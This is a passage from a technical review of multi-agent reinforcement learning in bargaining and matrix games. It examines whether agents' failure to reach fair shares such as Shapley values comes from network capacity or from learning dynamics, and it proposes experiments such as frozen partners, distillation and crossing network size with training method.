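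In the Platonia dilemma, six agents that share such a network and receive the same observation must all send the telegram with the same probability. The best probability is 1/6, which gives a 40 per cent chance that exactly one sends it. The expected reward is then 2.4 instead of 6, and neither a larger network nor more training can raise it. Rashid and colleagues avoid this problem by adding each agent's identity to the shared network's input.

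Networks that predict equilibria can have the same limit. Suppose two players get 1 each if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. Swapping the names of the actions leaves the game unchanged, so a network that treats actions alike must give both the same probability. This is an equilibrium, but each player gets only 0.5 on average. The network can't output either of the equilibria in which the players always choose the same action and get 1 each.

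This restriction does not prevent a network from predicting fair shares correctly, because the Shapley value already treats equal players equally. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest networks that exploit such symmetries as a next step.

A negotiating policy may need to treat equal players differently, or at least choose between them at random. In the stationary equilibrium of Propose-Accept for the five-player game, for example, proposers choose at random between teams that would accept equally small shares. Like the Q-learners in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always makes the offer with the highest estimated value can't randomize this way unless the values are tied. An agent may therefore be unable to play the equilibrium even if its network predicts the correct shares perfectly.

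### Fitting a whole negotiation

Training the agents' own network on every move of a policy that leads to the fair division would be a stronger test than predicting five Shapley values. The Hart–Mas-Colell protocol is suitable because its equilibrium is easy to calculate and gives each player exactly its Shapley value. If a proposer whose offer is refused has to leave with probability 0.1, the correct offers in the five-player game are as follows.

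| Proposer | Keeps | Offers each other large player | Offers each other small player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.270 | 0.295 | 0.145 |
| Small | 0.120 | 0.312 | 0.128 |

The responders accept these offers and refuse anything lower. Averaged over the five possible proposers, a large player gets 0.300 and a small one 0.133. An experimenter could calculate such offers for thousands of boards, including the smaller games that remain after a player has left, and train the network on them. If the agents normally choose moves by estimated value, the network should learn the values of all possible offers, including the abrupt change at each responder's threshold.

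The test should end with copies of the trained network negotiating on new boards, without further learning, because a network with a small average error can still fail to reach agreement. For example, after one large player leaves the five-player game, the remaining four all need each other, and each should accept 0.225. If the network always offers 0.220, the error is only 0.005, but the responders refuse every time. Eventually another player has to leave, and nobody gets anything.

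If the copies reach the Shapley values, the network can represent a fair negotiating policy, and a gap that appears when it learns from its own winnings must have another cause. In the five-player game, one possible cause is that a proposer can expect as much after a refusal as it would have kept from the correct offer. While all five players are present, that amount is 0.27 for a large player and 0.12 for a small one. Supervised training would teach the network the correct offer, but learning from winnings would not favor that offer over one that the others refuse.

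## How can the effect of learning be isolated?

A lookup table stores a separate number for every action in every situation, so it can represent any policy that depends only on the situations it lists. If agents that use tables still miss the fair division, the cause must be the protocol, the learning or information that the listed situations leave out. The ultimatum game is small enough for this test.

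### Q-learning in the ultimatum game

In *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two players repeatedly divide one unit of money. In each round, the proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. At the same time, the responder chooses one of these numbers as its acceptance threshold. If the offer is below the threshold, both get nothing. The players then swap roles.

Each player sees the offer and the threshold from the previous round, which makes nine possible situations. With three actions in each situation and one table for each role, a player's entire policy consists of 54 numbers. Q-learning updates one of them after every round:

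$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action taken, $r$ the payoff and $s'$ the next situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the old estimate the new result replaces, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose an entry is 3, the player receives 0.5, and the best entry for the next situation is 4. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the entry rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 3.6) = 3.11. Players take the action with the highest entry, except in 1 per cent of rounds, when they choose at random.

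An offer of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 are a Nash equilibrium, even in a single round, although the usual prediction is a low offer and a low threshold. The proposer would get nothing by offering less, and the responder would still get 0.5 with either of the lower thresholds. The game therefore has more than one equilibrium, and the table can represent all of them.

Zheng and colleagues measured the result after 100 million rounds of the game and found that it depended on both learning parameters. In the four cases in the table, they raised the share of random choices to 10 per cent.

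| Learning rate | Discount factor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly equal splits, with some low offers and low thresholds |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers and low thresholds |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Unstable; some proposers offer 0.5 to responders who would accept 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Nearly random offers, which responders accept |

### How the tables produce equal splits

The players first learn to reach agreement. Thresholds of 0.8 disappear because they so often prevent a deal, and then offers of 0.8 disappear too because proposers no longer need to be so generous. After about 60,000 rounds, nearly every round ends in a deal.

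An offer of 0.5 to a responder who would accept 0.3 doesn't last, because the proposer gains 0.2 by lowering its offer, while the responder gains nothing immediately by raising its threshold. Once both have reached 0.3, the responder may start to demand 0.5. Either the proposer gives in and the equal split becomes stable, or the responder goes back to accepting 0.3. Random exploration rarely changes the preferences once they have formed.

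The discount factor $\gamma$ affects whether a responder gains by refusing a low offer. Suppose the roles are fixed, which Zheng and colleagues found made little difference. Accepting 0.3 forever is worth $0.3/(1-\gamma)$ to the responder. Refusing for $k$ rounds and then getting 0.5 forever is worth $0.5\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, refusing is better if the proposer gives in within four rounds. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the responder loses more from even one refusal than it can gain later.

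The same calculation fits the results when Zheng and colleagues changed the low offer. With a low offer of 0.1, up to 15 refusals would be worthwhile, and nearly all outcomes were fair. With 0.25, the limit is six refusals, and about 80 per cent of outcomes were fair. With 0.45, a single refusal only breaks even, and fair and low outcomes were about equally common.

The learning rate, by contrast, determines how many refusals it takes to change the proposer's offer. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a low offer that the responder always accepts is worth 0.7/0.1 = 7 to the proposer, and an equal split is worth 5. A refused low offer earns nothing, and if the players then move to the equal split, the discounted future reward is 4.5. With $\alpha = 0.9$, one refusal cuts the entry for the low offer from 7 to 4.75, which is below 5, so the proposer immediately switches to the equal split. A single random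 refusal can therefore overturn a settled policy. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the switch takes 16 refusals in that situation with no acceptance in between, so only a persistent responder can change the proposer's policy.

Only the comparison between learning rates isolates the effect of learning. Changing the discount factor also changes what the players are trying to maximise, and a responder that hardly values the future is right to accept 0.3. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping the discount factor at 0.9 leaves the game, the table and the objective unchanged, so any difference in the outcome must come from learning.

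As in weighted voting, averages can hide differences between groups. If 80 per cent of pairs reach the fair, equal split and the rest settle on a low offer of 0.25, responders get 0.45 on average, which is close to an equal split even though a fifth of the pairs are far from it.

Learning alone can create inequality between identical players. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with nothing to divide. Two players cooperate most when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high. Near the boundary between high cooperation and complete defection, one player earns much more than the other, although the game gives both the same options and payoffs. The review cautions that other learning models may reproduce the same patterns, so a match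 with human behaviour is weak evidence that people learn this way.

### What a table can leave out

An agent that learns with a table can still lack information about the game. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, tested a version in which the proposer's table listed only its own last offer, not the responder's last threshold, which reduced the nine situations to three. When neither player gave weight to fairness, both settled on 0.3. With nine situations and the same learning parameters, most pairs reached the equal split.

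The smaller table can still represent a proposer who always offers 0.5, but not one who responds to the last threshold, such as by raising the offer when the responder has just demanded more. Checking only whether a network can represent the fair policy would not reveal this problem, because the missing input affects how the players reach that policy.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both players a second table, which tracked a reward for equal payoffs. With more weight on this table, proposers offered 0.5 almost every time. The responders' behaviour was less regular. With a fairness reward of 0.2, they mostly demanded 0.5 when the table's weight was 0.2, accepted 0.3 more often when it was 0.5, and went back to demanding 0.5 when it was 0.8.

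The reward scheme offers a simpler explanation of the middle case than forgiveness, which is how Zhang and colleagues interpret it. Once proposers offer 0.5, responders' thresholds matter only when a proposer experiments with a lower offer. If the fairness weight is $\omega$, accepting 0.3 earns the responder $0.3(1-\omega)$ in that round. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which counts as equal and earns $0.2\omega$. Refusing is therefore better if $\omega$ exceeds 0.6, which lies between the two weights where the responders changed their behaviour.

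A lookup-table test of Propose-Accept would need many more entries. On a single board with two large players, three small ones and 20 coins, a proposer can choose from 9,234 divisions that could win. If each of the 500,000 training games lasted one round, each player would propose about 100,000 times and could try each of these divisions only about 11 times. With 10 coins there are only 1,001 divisions in total, so a player could try each about 100 times. An experimenter should also train the original network on this smaller game. Otherwise, either the table or the change in coins could explain a different result.

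### Why responders learn slowly

Suppose proposers in the game with three offers choose 0.5 except in the 1 per cent of rounds when they choose at random. A responder who demands 0.5 then refuses an offer of 0.3 about once every 300 rounds and loses an average of 0.001 per round. A proposer who offers 0.3 to this responder loses 0.5 every time. Since learning depends on differences in payoff, the proposer quickly learns to avoid refusals, while the responder has almost no reason to become less demanding.

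Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied this asymmetry in large populations of proposers and responders who divide 40 units. A proposer can offer any whole number from 1 to 40, and a responder's strategy is the smallest offer it accepts. If $x_i$ is the fraction of proposers who offer $i$, it changes according to

$$\dot{x}_i = (1-\delta)\,x_i(\pi_i - \bar{\pi}) + \delta(\theta_i - x_i)$$

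The first term makes an offer more common if its average payoff $\pi_i$ is higher than the population average $\bar{\pi}$. The second term adds noise from the fraction $\delta$ of learners who confuse the game with another one and make offer $i$ with probability $\theta_i$ (1/40 in the main calculations). Responders follow the same kind of equation with their own noise level.

In only one equilibrium would responders accept every possible offer, and there proposers offer 1. Gale and colleagues started both populations with all strategies equally common. Without noise, the most common offer at the end was 9. With noise in both populations, the most common final offer depended on which population was noisier.

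| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Most common final offer |
|---|---|
| At least 10 times as high | 9 |
| Equal | 7 |
| One tenth | 2 or 3 |
| One hundredth or less | 1 |

A small share of responders who refuse anything below 9 is enough to support an offer of 9. A proposer keeps 31 units by offering 9 and 32 by offering 8, so the lower offer earns less on average if more than 1 in 32 responders refuse it. Responders lose almost nothing by refusing low offers. If 1 per cent of proposers choose at random and the rest offer 9, a responder who insists on at least 9 loses only 0.009 units per game compared with one who accepts everything.

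Gale and colleagues argue that responders should be the noisier side because their mistakes lose them so little. In their model, this noise moves the outcome away from the usual prediction, but responders still get only 9 out of 40, or 22.5 per cent, well short of the fair, equal split.

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, compared the ultimatum game with two others in which theory also predicts that one player gets nearly everything. In the market game, nine buyers bid for one seller's object. In the best-shot game, two players contribute to a public good in turn, and only the larger contribution counts. Theory predicts that the first player contributes nothing and earns $3.70, while the second earns $0.42.

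People who played the market game ten times quickly approached the predicted outcome. In the ultimatum game, players divided 1,000 tokens, and proposers in all four countries most often demanded 500 in the first round. By the tenth round, the most common demand was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia, but it had risen to 600 in Israel and was split between 550 and 600 in Japan.

Roth and Erev then simulated players with a simple learning rule. After each game, a player adds its payoff to its propensity to play the strategy it just used, and it plays strategies with higher propensities more often. The simulated players soon reached the predicted outcome in the market and best-shot games from a wide range of starting points, but not in the ultimatum game. The ultimatum result is therefore probably not due to the rule being unable to learn very unequal outcomes.

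The size of the payoffs helps explain the difference. If payoffs are counted in tokens, a responder who accepts 5 tokens adds 5 to its propensity to accept such offers, while a proposer whose equal split is accepted adds 500 to its propensity to offer one. Proposers can therefore give up low offers long before responders learn to accept them, and responders then get few chances to learn. In the market game, a buyer who bids too low earns nothing, so competition keeps pushing bids up.

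Responders also have weak incentives in Propose-Accept, although a refusal there can lead to another round. In the stationary equilibrium of the game with weights of 0.4 and 0.2, a divisible reward and a 90 per cent chance of another round, the proposer loses on average 0.357 of the reward, or about 7 coins out of 20, if a partner refuses. A partner offered exactly its threshold loses nothing by refusing. Proposers may therefore learn to offer slightly more than the threshold to guard against refusal.

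The weak incentive to accept helps responders in the ultimatum game, but it doesn't explain why strong agents got too little in weighted voting, where it can help them. Proposers invite large players more often than small ones, so if every proposer paid each partner one extra coin out of 20 and chose the same teams as before, a large player's expected share would rise from 0.286 to 0.294, closer to its Shapley value of 0.300.

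### A billion games without repetition

Learning can also determine which equilibrium agents reach when they have large networks and complete information. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) trained two networks on about a billion random matrix games, which are not about fairness. Each network receives both players' payoffs and outputs a probability for each of its actions. The chance that a game repeats is practically zero, so the networks must learn a general way to play.

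The training signal is regret, the difference between what a player could have earned with its best action and what it earned, given the other player's strategy. Each network adjusts its weights to reduce its own squared regret. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both regrets are zero, so regret also measures how close the trained networks are to equilibrium.

Condorelli and Furlan tested the networks on 131,072 new games. For each game, they took the larger of the two players' regrets as a fraction of that player's payoff range. In games with two actions per player, the average was 0.001, compared with 0.259 for random play. With three actions, it was 0.012, compared with 0.213. The networks did worse in games whose only equilibrium requires randomisation, averaging 0.007 with two actions and 0.034 with three.

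When a game had several equilibria, the networks usually chose the risk-dominant one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance as a way to choose between equilibria when players are unsure what the others will do. In a two-action game with two equilibria that don't involve randomisation, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. (Condorelli and Furlan's text has the smaller product, which appears to be a slip.) In the stag hunt, a hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses 4 − 3 = 1, while one who goes for the stag when the other hunts hares loses 3 − 1 = 2. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for the stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hares, so hunting hares is risk dominant, although both hunters would earn more from the stag.

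The networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99 per cent of two-action games with several equilibria and in 76 per cent of three-action ones. In two-action games where a different equilibrium was better for both players, the networks still chose the risk-dominant one 98 per cent of the time.

The same tendency could favour a fair or an unfair division, depending on the protocol. Suppose two players must choose between an equal split and a split of 0.7 and 0.3. In one protocol, each player names a division, and both get nothing if they disagree. In the other, the first player makes an ultimatum offer of 0.3 or 0.5, while the second sets either 0.3 or 0.5 as the lowest offer they will accept.

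| Protocol | Product for the equal split | Product for 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both name a division | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Offer and threshold | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |

In the first protocol, risk dominance favours the equal split, and the product it compares is the one the Nash bargaining solution maximises. In the second, it favours the unequal split, because a responder who already gets 0.5 loses nothing by lowering its threshold, which makes the equal split's product zero. These are predictions, since Condorelli and Furlan did not train their networks on bargaining games.

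### Learning or capacity?

One experiment by Condorelli and Furlan separates learning from capacity fairly cleanly. They kept the network for two-action games but showed each player only the action its opponent took, not the probabilities behind it. They also lowered the initial learning rate. In games whose only equilibrium requires randomisation, average regret rose from 0.007 to 0.06. When they also replaced squared regret with ordinary regret, it reached 0.18, which is worse than random play. The network could represent nearly correct strategies, as the original version showed, so the later failures must come from the training.

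Training probably also explains why the networks choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, though the evidence for this is less direct. Regret is zero at every equilibrium, so the objective does not favor the risk-dominant one. Picking the equilibrium that is better for both players takes only a few comparisons between payoffs, which should be easy for a network with 463,362 parameters and eight inputs. Training the same network to pick that equilibrium by supervised learning could confirm that it is able to.

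The preference for the hare seems to arise early in training. Untrained networks choose more or less at random, and against a random partner in the stag hunt, hunting the stag earns 2.5 on average and hunting the hare earns 3. Each network therefore starts to favour the hare, which makes the hare an even better choice for the other. In a separate experiment, Condorelli and Furlan hid the opponent's payoffs, and the networks learned to play the best response to a random opponent.

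### Changing only the learning

An experimenter can apply the same idea to bargaining by first teaching the agents the fair policy through supervised training, then letting them continue to learn from their own winnings. That policy must be an equilibrium of the bargaining protocol, as it is in Hart and Mas-Colell's, because otherwise drifting away from it would not be evidence of poor learning.

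A second group should start from random weights and play as many games as the first. If both groups end up with the same shares, the starting point did not cause the gap. If the first group stays at the fair division and the second ends up at a different division, the network can represent the fair policy, but training from random weights doesn't reach it.

Roth and Erev's simulations come close to this design. They gave simulated players in the ultimatum game the opening behaviour of people from different countries and kept the learning rule the same. The simulated groups then moved apart in much the same way as the human players had. The model of Gale and colleagues produces an even simpler version of this result. Without noise, every Nash equilibrium is a resting point, so a population that starts with everyone offering and demanding half stays there.

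Changing the learning rate for only some agents tests whether the pace of adaptation matters. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who learns much faster than the responder faces an almost fixed threshold and can adapt its offer to it. If the responder learns much faster, it faces almost fixed offers and has time to learn to accept the low ones. In a related test, Gale and colleagues' model used separate noise levels, which moved the most common offer from 1 to 9. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with Q-learners is less informative here because both players had the same learning rate.

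In weighted voting, one could give the strong players a higher learning rate in half the runs and the weak players a higher rate in the other half. If the strong players' shares depended on who learned faster, learning would have to be part of the explanation, because the rules and the network would be the same in every run. If the shares didn't change, the pace of learning would be an unlikely cause, but too little exploration by both groups could still be one.

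Bachrach and colleagues did a small part of the frozen-partner test when they placed a hand-written bot, whose policy never changed, among four learning agents. A full test would freeze four trained agents at a time and cover all five positions. But if a proposer always offers half, a responder earns the same with any threshold up to half. Further training won't increase the responder's winnings, even if its threshold is why proposers offer so much.

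With frozen partners, one can also calculate an agent's best response instead of relying on more training. The agent's possible gain is

$$g_i = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where the maximum is over all policies, including any that its network can't represent. The regret that Condorelli and Furlan report is this quantity for matrix games. For Propose-Accept agents without memory, the calculation is manageable on a single board:

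1. Run the partners' networks on every possible offer to find the probability that they accept it, and record the offers they make themselves.
2. Guess what the agent can expect at the start of another round.
3. Using this guess, find the agent's most profitable offer and decide which of the partners' offers it should accept.
4. Calculate the expected payoff from these choices, use it as the new guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

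Suppose a strong agent earns 0.27 and its best response would earn 0.29. If further training of the same network against the frozen partners also reaches 0.29, the network can represent a better policy that the original training failed to find. If earnings stay at 0.27, the network may be too limited or the training may still be inadequate. Testing whether the network can learn the best response from supervised examples would help to distinguish the two.

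Shares can be far from their predicted values even when a player could gain very little by changing strategy. In the model of Gale and colleagues, the responder who insists on 9 units out of 40 receives them, although the usual prediction is 1. This responder could gain only 0.009 units by changing strategy, or about 0.0002 of the total, which is less than the average regret of Condorelli and Furlan's best networks.

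## What does changing the size of the network show?

One way to test whether a network is too small to represent a good bargaining policy is to enlarge it and see whether the agents' outcomes move closer to the fair ones. Bachrach and colleagues varied the size of their 64-unit layers by just 25 per cent, and they reported only that the agents still beat the bots.

A fuller comparison of network sizes would be easy to run but hard to interpret, because adding units also changes the starting point, speed and stability of training. A gap from the fair outcome that stays the same in larger networks could still come from a limit on what they can represent, since the enlarged VDN and QMIX networks had the same structural faults as the originals.

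The choice of benchmark matters here too. For example, on the board with weights of 8, 7, 5, 5 and 5, the stationary equilibrium with a divisible reward is an equal split. A larger network that played this equilibrium more accurately would therefore move away from the Shapley value.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) found in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that a larger network can change behaviour in opposite directions in different games. Their two games are about cooperation, not fair shares.

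In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice disappears for a while, leaving all the apples to the other player. Firing earns no direct reward, and frequent firing counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance of it gets a reward, which is larger if both are in range. Hunting without the other wolf counts as defection.

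The agents learned independently with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of action values with a network. Leibo and colleagues compared two network sizes. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack.

They explain this by the complexity of each behaviour. Hitting a moving rival is difficult, whereas a player can pick apples while paying little attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, cooperation is the difficult behaviour because the wolves have to coordinate their movements. On this account, a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is more complex, cooperative or not.

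The account doesn't show whether the smaller network couldn't represent the complex behaviour or just learned it more slowly. The default network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, produced very aggressive play when apples were scarce, so a network of that size can represent aiming and firing. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose. A network that learned faster would therefore fire more after the same 40 million steps, even if the slower one eventually caught up.

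Leibo and colleagues also found that agents defected more in both games when they gave more weight to future rewards, and less in both when they learned from a larger store of past experience. Only network size had opposite effects in the two games, so enlarging the network did not simply have the same effect as giving more weight to future rewards or learning from more past experience.

By the same reasoning, small networks should produce more equal shares in Propose-Accept. Offering similar amounts to any winning team is simple, while using a strong position requires an agent to read the weights and judge what each partner will accept. Bachrach and colleagues found shares that were more equal than the Shapley value prescribes, but slow learning would also produce such shares.

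### Ten networks of different shapes

Spiliopoulos (2009), in *Neural networks as a learning paradigm for general normal form games*, compared ten network shapes in random matrix games with three actions per player. These games do not involve fairness either. In each of a million rounds, he paired the networks at random and gave each pair a new game. He then trained each network towards the action that would have been best against its opponent's choice.

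The table shows six of the ten shapes. The parameter counts follow from the shapes. For games with exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, the third column gives the share in which both players chose that equilibrium. The fourth column shows how often a network chose the best reply to an opponent with a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does.

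| Hidden layers | Parameters | Both play the equilibrium | Best reply to a dominant action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 0.317 | 0.464 | 0.146 |
| One of 5 units | 113 | 0.345 | 0.521 | 0.162 |
| One of 20 | 443 | 0.391 | 0.650 | 0.198 |
| Two of 20 | 863 | 0.429 | 0.720 | 0.197 |
| One of 50 | 1,103 | 0.413 | 0.683 | 0.214 |
| Three of 50 | 6,203 | 0.439 | 0.772 | 0.206 |

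The smallest networks have provable limits on what they can represent. A network without hidden layers adds up the payoffs with fixed weights, so the effect of the player's own payoffs in one column can't depend on the opponent's payoffs. Replying to an opponent's dominant action requires that dependence. A network with five units in its first layer reduces the 18 payoffs to five weighted sums, so some payoff changes that alter the equilibrium don't change its output.

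Two hidden layers of 20 units are enough for games of this kind, except where payoffs are nearly tied, because the hand-built network described earlier solves them all with layers of 18 and 9. Networks with three layers of 50 have seven times as many parameters but did hardly better. Average payoffs were still rising when Spiliopoulos stopped the training, so the differences between the larger networks may partly reflect how far each had got in learning.

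A network's partners affected its success more than its last few thousand parameters did. In a separate simulation, all ten networks had three layers of 50, and both players chose the equilibrium in 62 per cent of games. The same shape reached only 44 per cent among mixed partners. Part of the difference arises because a partner's mistake counts against both players. If the two players' choices are independent, the figures for all ten networks imply that this shape chose its own equilibrium action about 71 per cent of the time in the mixed population and 79 per cent among networks of the same shape. Most of the fall in joint success therefore came from the partners' choices. The rest came from the network's own choices, which makes sense because an equilibrium action need not be the best reply to a partner who plays something else.

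Enlarging all five agents' networks in a negotiation changes both what each agent can compute and what it has to learn about the others. Enlarging one agent's network at a time would help separate these two effects.

In *Learning backward induction*, Spiliopoulos (2009) used supervised training, without partners, to teach networks the equilibrium of two-stage games. As he increased the number of hidden layers from one to five, accuracy on the training games rose from 80 to 90 per cent, while average accuracy on four sets of test games fell from 74 to 70 per cent. He attributes this drop to overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. But accuracy fell only on the three test sets in which he had altered the games, for example by setting all the first-stage payoffs to zero. On the fourth, which contained new games of the same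 kind as in training, it rose slightly, from 71 to 73 per cent. A larger bargaining network could likewise do better on ordinary new boards and worse on unusually unequal ones, so studies should report the gap separately for each.

### Extra units that only steady the training

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, give a clear example of size affecting learning rather than representation. Their agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, another game without a reward to divide, and can punish their partners after each round. They compared networks with one hidden layer of 64 or 128 units over 20 runs. The confidence interval for the rate of cooperation was much wider with 64 units, which means the runs differed more.

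The extra hidden units must have helped by making training more reliable, not by letting the networks represent more, at least in the version where agents don't choose their partners. In that version, the network that decides whether to cooperate and the one that decides whether to punish each receive only the two players' last actions. This gives four possible situations, and a handful of hidden units can assign any values to them.

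Adding units doesn't always have this effect. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describe how hard it is to add parameters in reinforcement learning without losing performance. The remedies they list include normalising the signals between layers, adding connections that skip layers and removing some of the weights during training. But Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) found in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* that large networks make learning more stable in many ways.

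These findings are compatible if size helps up to a point that depends on the task and the training method. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that performance on cooperative tasks rose with size and then levelled off, sooner on the easier tasks. The agents learned from stored games, so changes in their partners during training could not have caused the plateau.

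### How training can reduce usable capacity

A bargaining network has to keep fitting new targets, because the value of an offer changes as the responders learn. After a long time fitting the old values, it may be worse at fitting new ones than a newly initialized network of the same shape. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem capacity loss, and most later studies call it loss of plasticity. The network could still represent the same functions with the right weights, but training can no longer reach all of those functions from the current weights.

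One way this happens is through a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If training makes that input negative in every situation, the unit stops contributing. Its weights also stop changing, because small adjustments to them have no effect on the output. If 24 units in a layer of 64 are in this state, only 40 still contribute.

In *MEAL* (2025), agents trained repeatedly on a sequence of ten multi-agent tasks. The share of inactive units in the network grew, and the agents' learning deteriorated. Although training lasted more than ten billion steps, the deterioration was smaller than in earlier studies, perhaps because the network had a separate set of outputs for each task. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) describes a different fault, in which a unit's weights grow so large that each update barely changes them. This fault occurs mainly in the mixing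 network, the part of methods such as QMIX that combines the agents' value estimates. Independent bargaining agents have no mixing network, so the fault may affect them less.

In both studies the experimenters switched the task, but in bargaining the partners change gradually. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) argues that partners who learn at the same time can make plasticity loss worse, and that agents may overfit to the first conventions they settle on. It also notes that little work has applied remedies for plasticity loss to multi-agent coordination.

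A bargaining network trained for a long time on noisy winnings has not necessarily lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents on three control tasks and added noise to their observations and actions. The noise sped up plasticity loss in harder tasks but helped preserve plasticity in easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, unstable value estimates did more damage than plasticity loss. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the spread of an agent's random actions affects how much plasticity it loses, and they say researchers have not clearly identified the causes.

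To test whether bargaining training has reduced a network's usable capacity, experimenters can train the network on correct offers with supervised learning, then do the same with a fresh network of the same shape. If the fresh network fits the offers much better, the bargaining training has reduced the first network's capacity. In that case, a larger network might come closer to the fair outcome only because it can lose more units before its play suffers.

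Fu and colleagues offer a broader way to separate the sources of error. They use oracles, exact answers that replace quantities an agent would normally have to estimate, to study errors from function approximation, limited samples and non-stationarity in Q-learning. One could adapt the idea to a small Propose-Accept board by training the same network in three ways:

1. On the exact value of each offer against frozen partners. Any remaining error comes from fitting those values.
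2. On winnings from games against the same frozen partners. The additional error comes from noise and from offers that the agent seldom tries.
3. On winnings from games against partners who are still learning. The further error comes from their changes.

Repeating this with a larger network would show which of the errors its size reduces.

### Copying a large network's policy into a small one

Suppose agents with large networks reach a different division from agents with small ones. Policy distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, can test whether the small network is able to represent the large one's policy:

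1. Freeze the large network after bargaining training.
2. Record its outputs in many situations, including ones that only the small network's mistakes would lead to.
3. Train a fresh small network with supervised learning to reproduce those outputs.
4. Let copies of the small network negotiate with one another on new boards, without further learning.

In an invented example, strong players get 0.29 with large networks and 0.26 with small ones. Small networks are then trained to imitate the large ones. If these copies also get 0.29, a small network can represent the better policy, so the original shortfall came from learning. If they get 0.26, the small network may be too limited, or the imitation may have failed. Copying a large network into a new one of the same size tests the imitation method. If that copy gets 0.29, a limit in the small network becomes more likely, though a better method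 of copying might still succeed.

If the strong players drifted from 0.29 back to 0.26 after the successful copies resumed learning from their own winnings, that would mean ordinary training does not keep the small network at the better policy.

Unlike supervised training on correct offers, this method doesn't require anyone to calculate an equilibrium, so it would also work in Team Patches. But it shows only whether the small network can imitate the large one. If neither network has learned to play well, even a perfect copy doesn't show whether the small one could represent a better policy.

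### Crossing size with training

The other design varies network size and training method together. The table uses invented numbers to show how far a strong player's average share falls below its share in the protocol equilibrium. The improved training might include more games and a learning rate chosen separately for each network size.

| Invented shortfalls | Standard training | Improved training |
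|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Large network | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The benefit of a larger network depends on the training method, which statisticians call an interaction. With standard training, the larger network halves the shortfall from 0.06 to 0.03, which on its own would suggest that the small network lacked capacity. With improved training, the shortfall is 0.01 for both networks. The interaction is therefore (0.06 − 0.03) − (0.01 − 0.01) = 0.03.

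The most useful result in the table is that agents with the small network can come within 0.01 of the equilibrium share. Their extra shortfall of 0.05 under standard training was therefore an effect of learning. An experimenter should still check how much each agent could gain by changing its policy, in case two mistakes cancelled out.

If the small network's shortfall had stayed at 0.06 with improved training while the large one's fell to 0.01, it would be more plausible that the small network couldn't represent the fair policy. But the new training method might also suit large networks better, so the next step would be to try copying the large network's policy into the small one. If all four shortfalls had been 0.03, neither size nor this change in training would have mattered. The rules of the game couldn't explain that shortfall, because the benchmark is already an equilibrium under those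 rules, but the agents might have settled on a different equilibrium or explored too little.

The interaction can be misleading on its own. Suppose that moving from the smaller to the larger network cuts the shortfall from 0.06 to 0.03 with standard training and from 0.02 to 0.01 with improved training. The reductions are 0.03 and 0.01, so the interaction is 0.02. But the larger network halves the shortfall in both cases, so there is no interaction in proportional terms.

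*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests several network sizes with each of three training methods. On one group of tasks, the method that imitates the stored games did much worse than the other two, and larger networks helped less than they did on other tasks. Since these tasks are cooperative, they don't show how network size or training method would affect the way agents divide a payoff.

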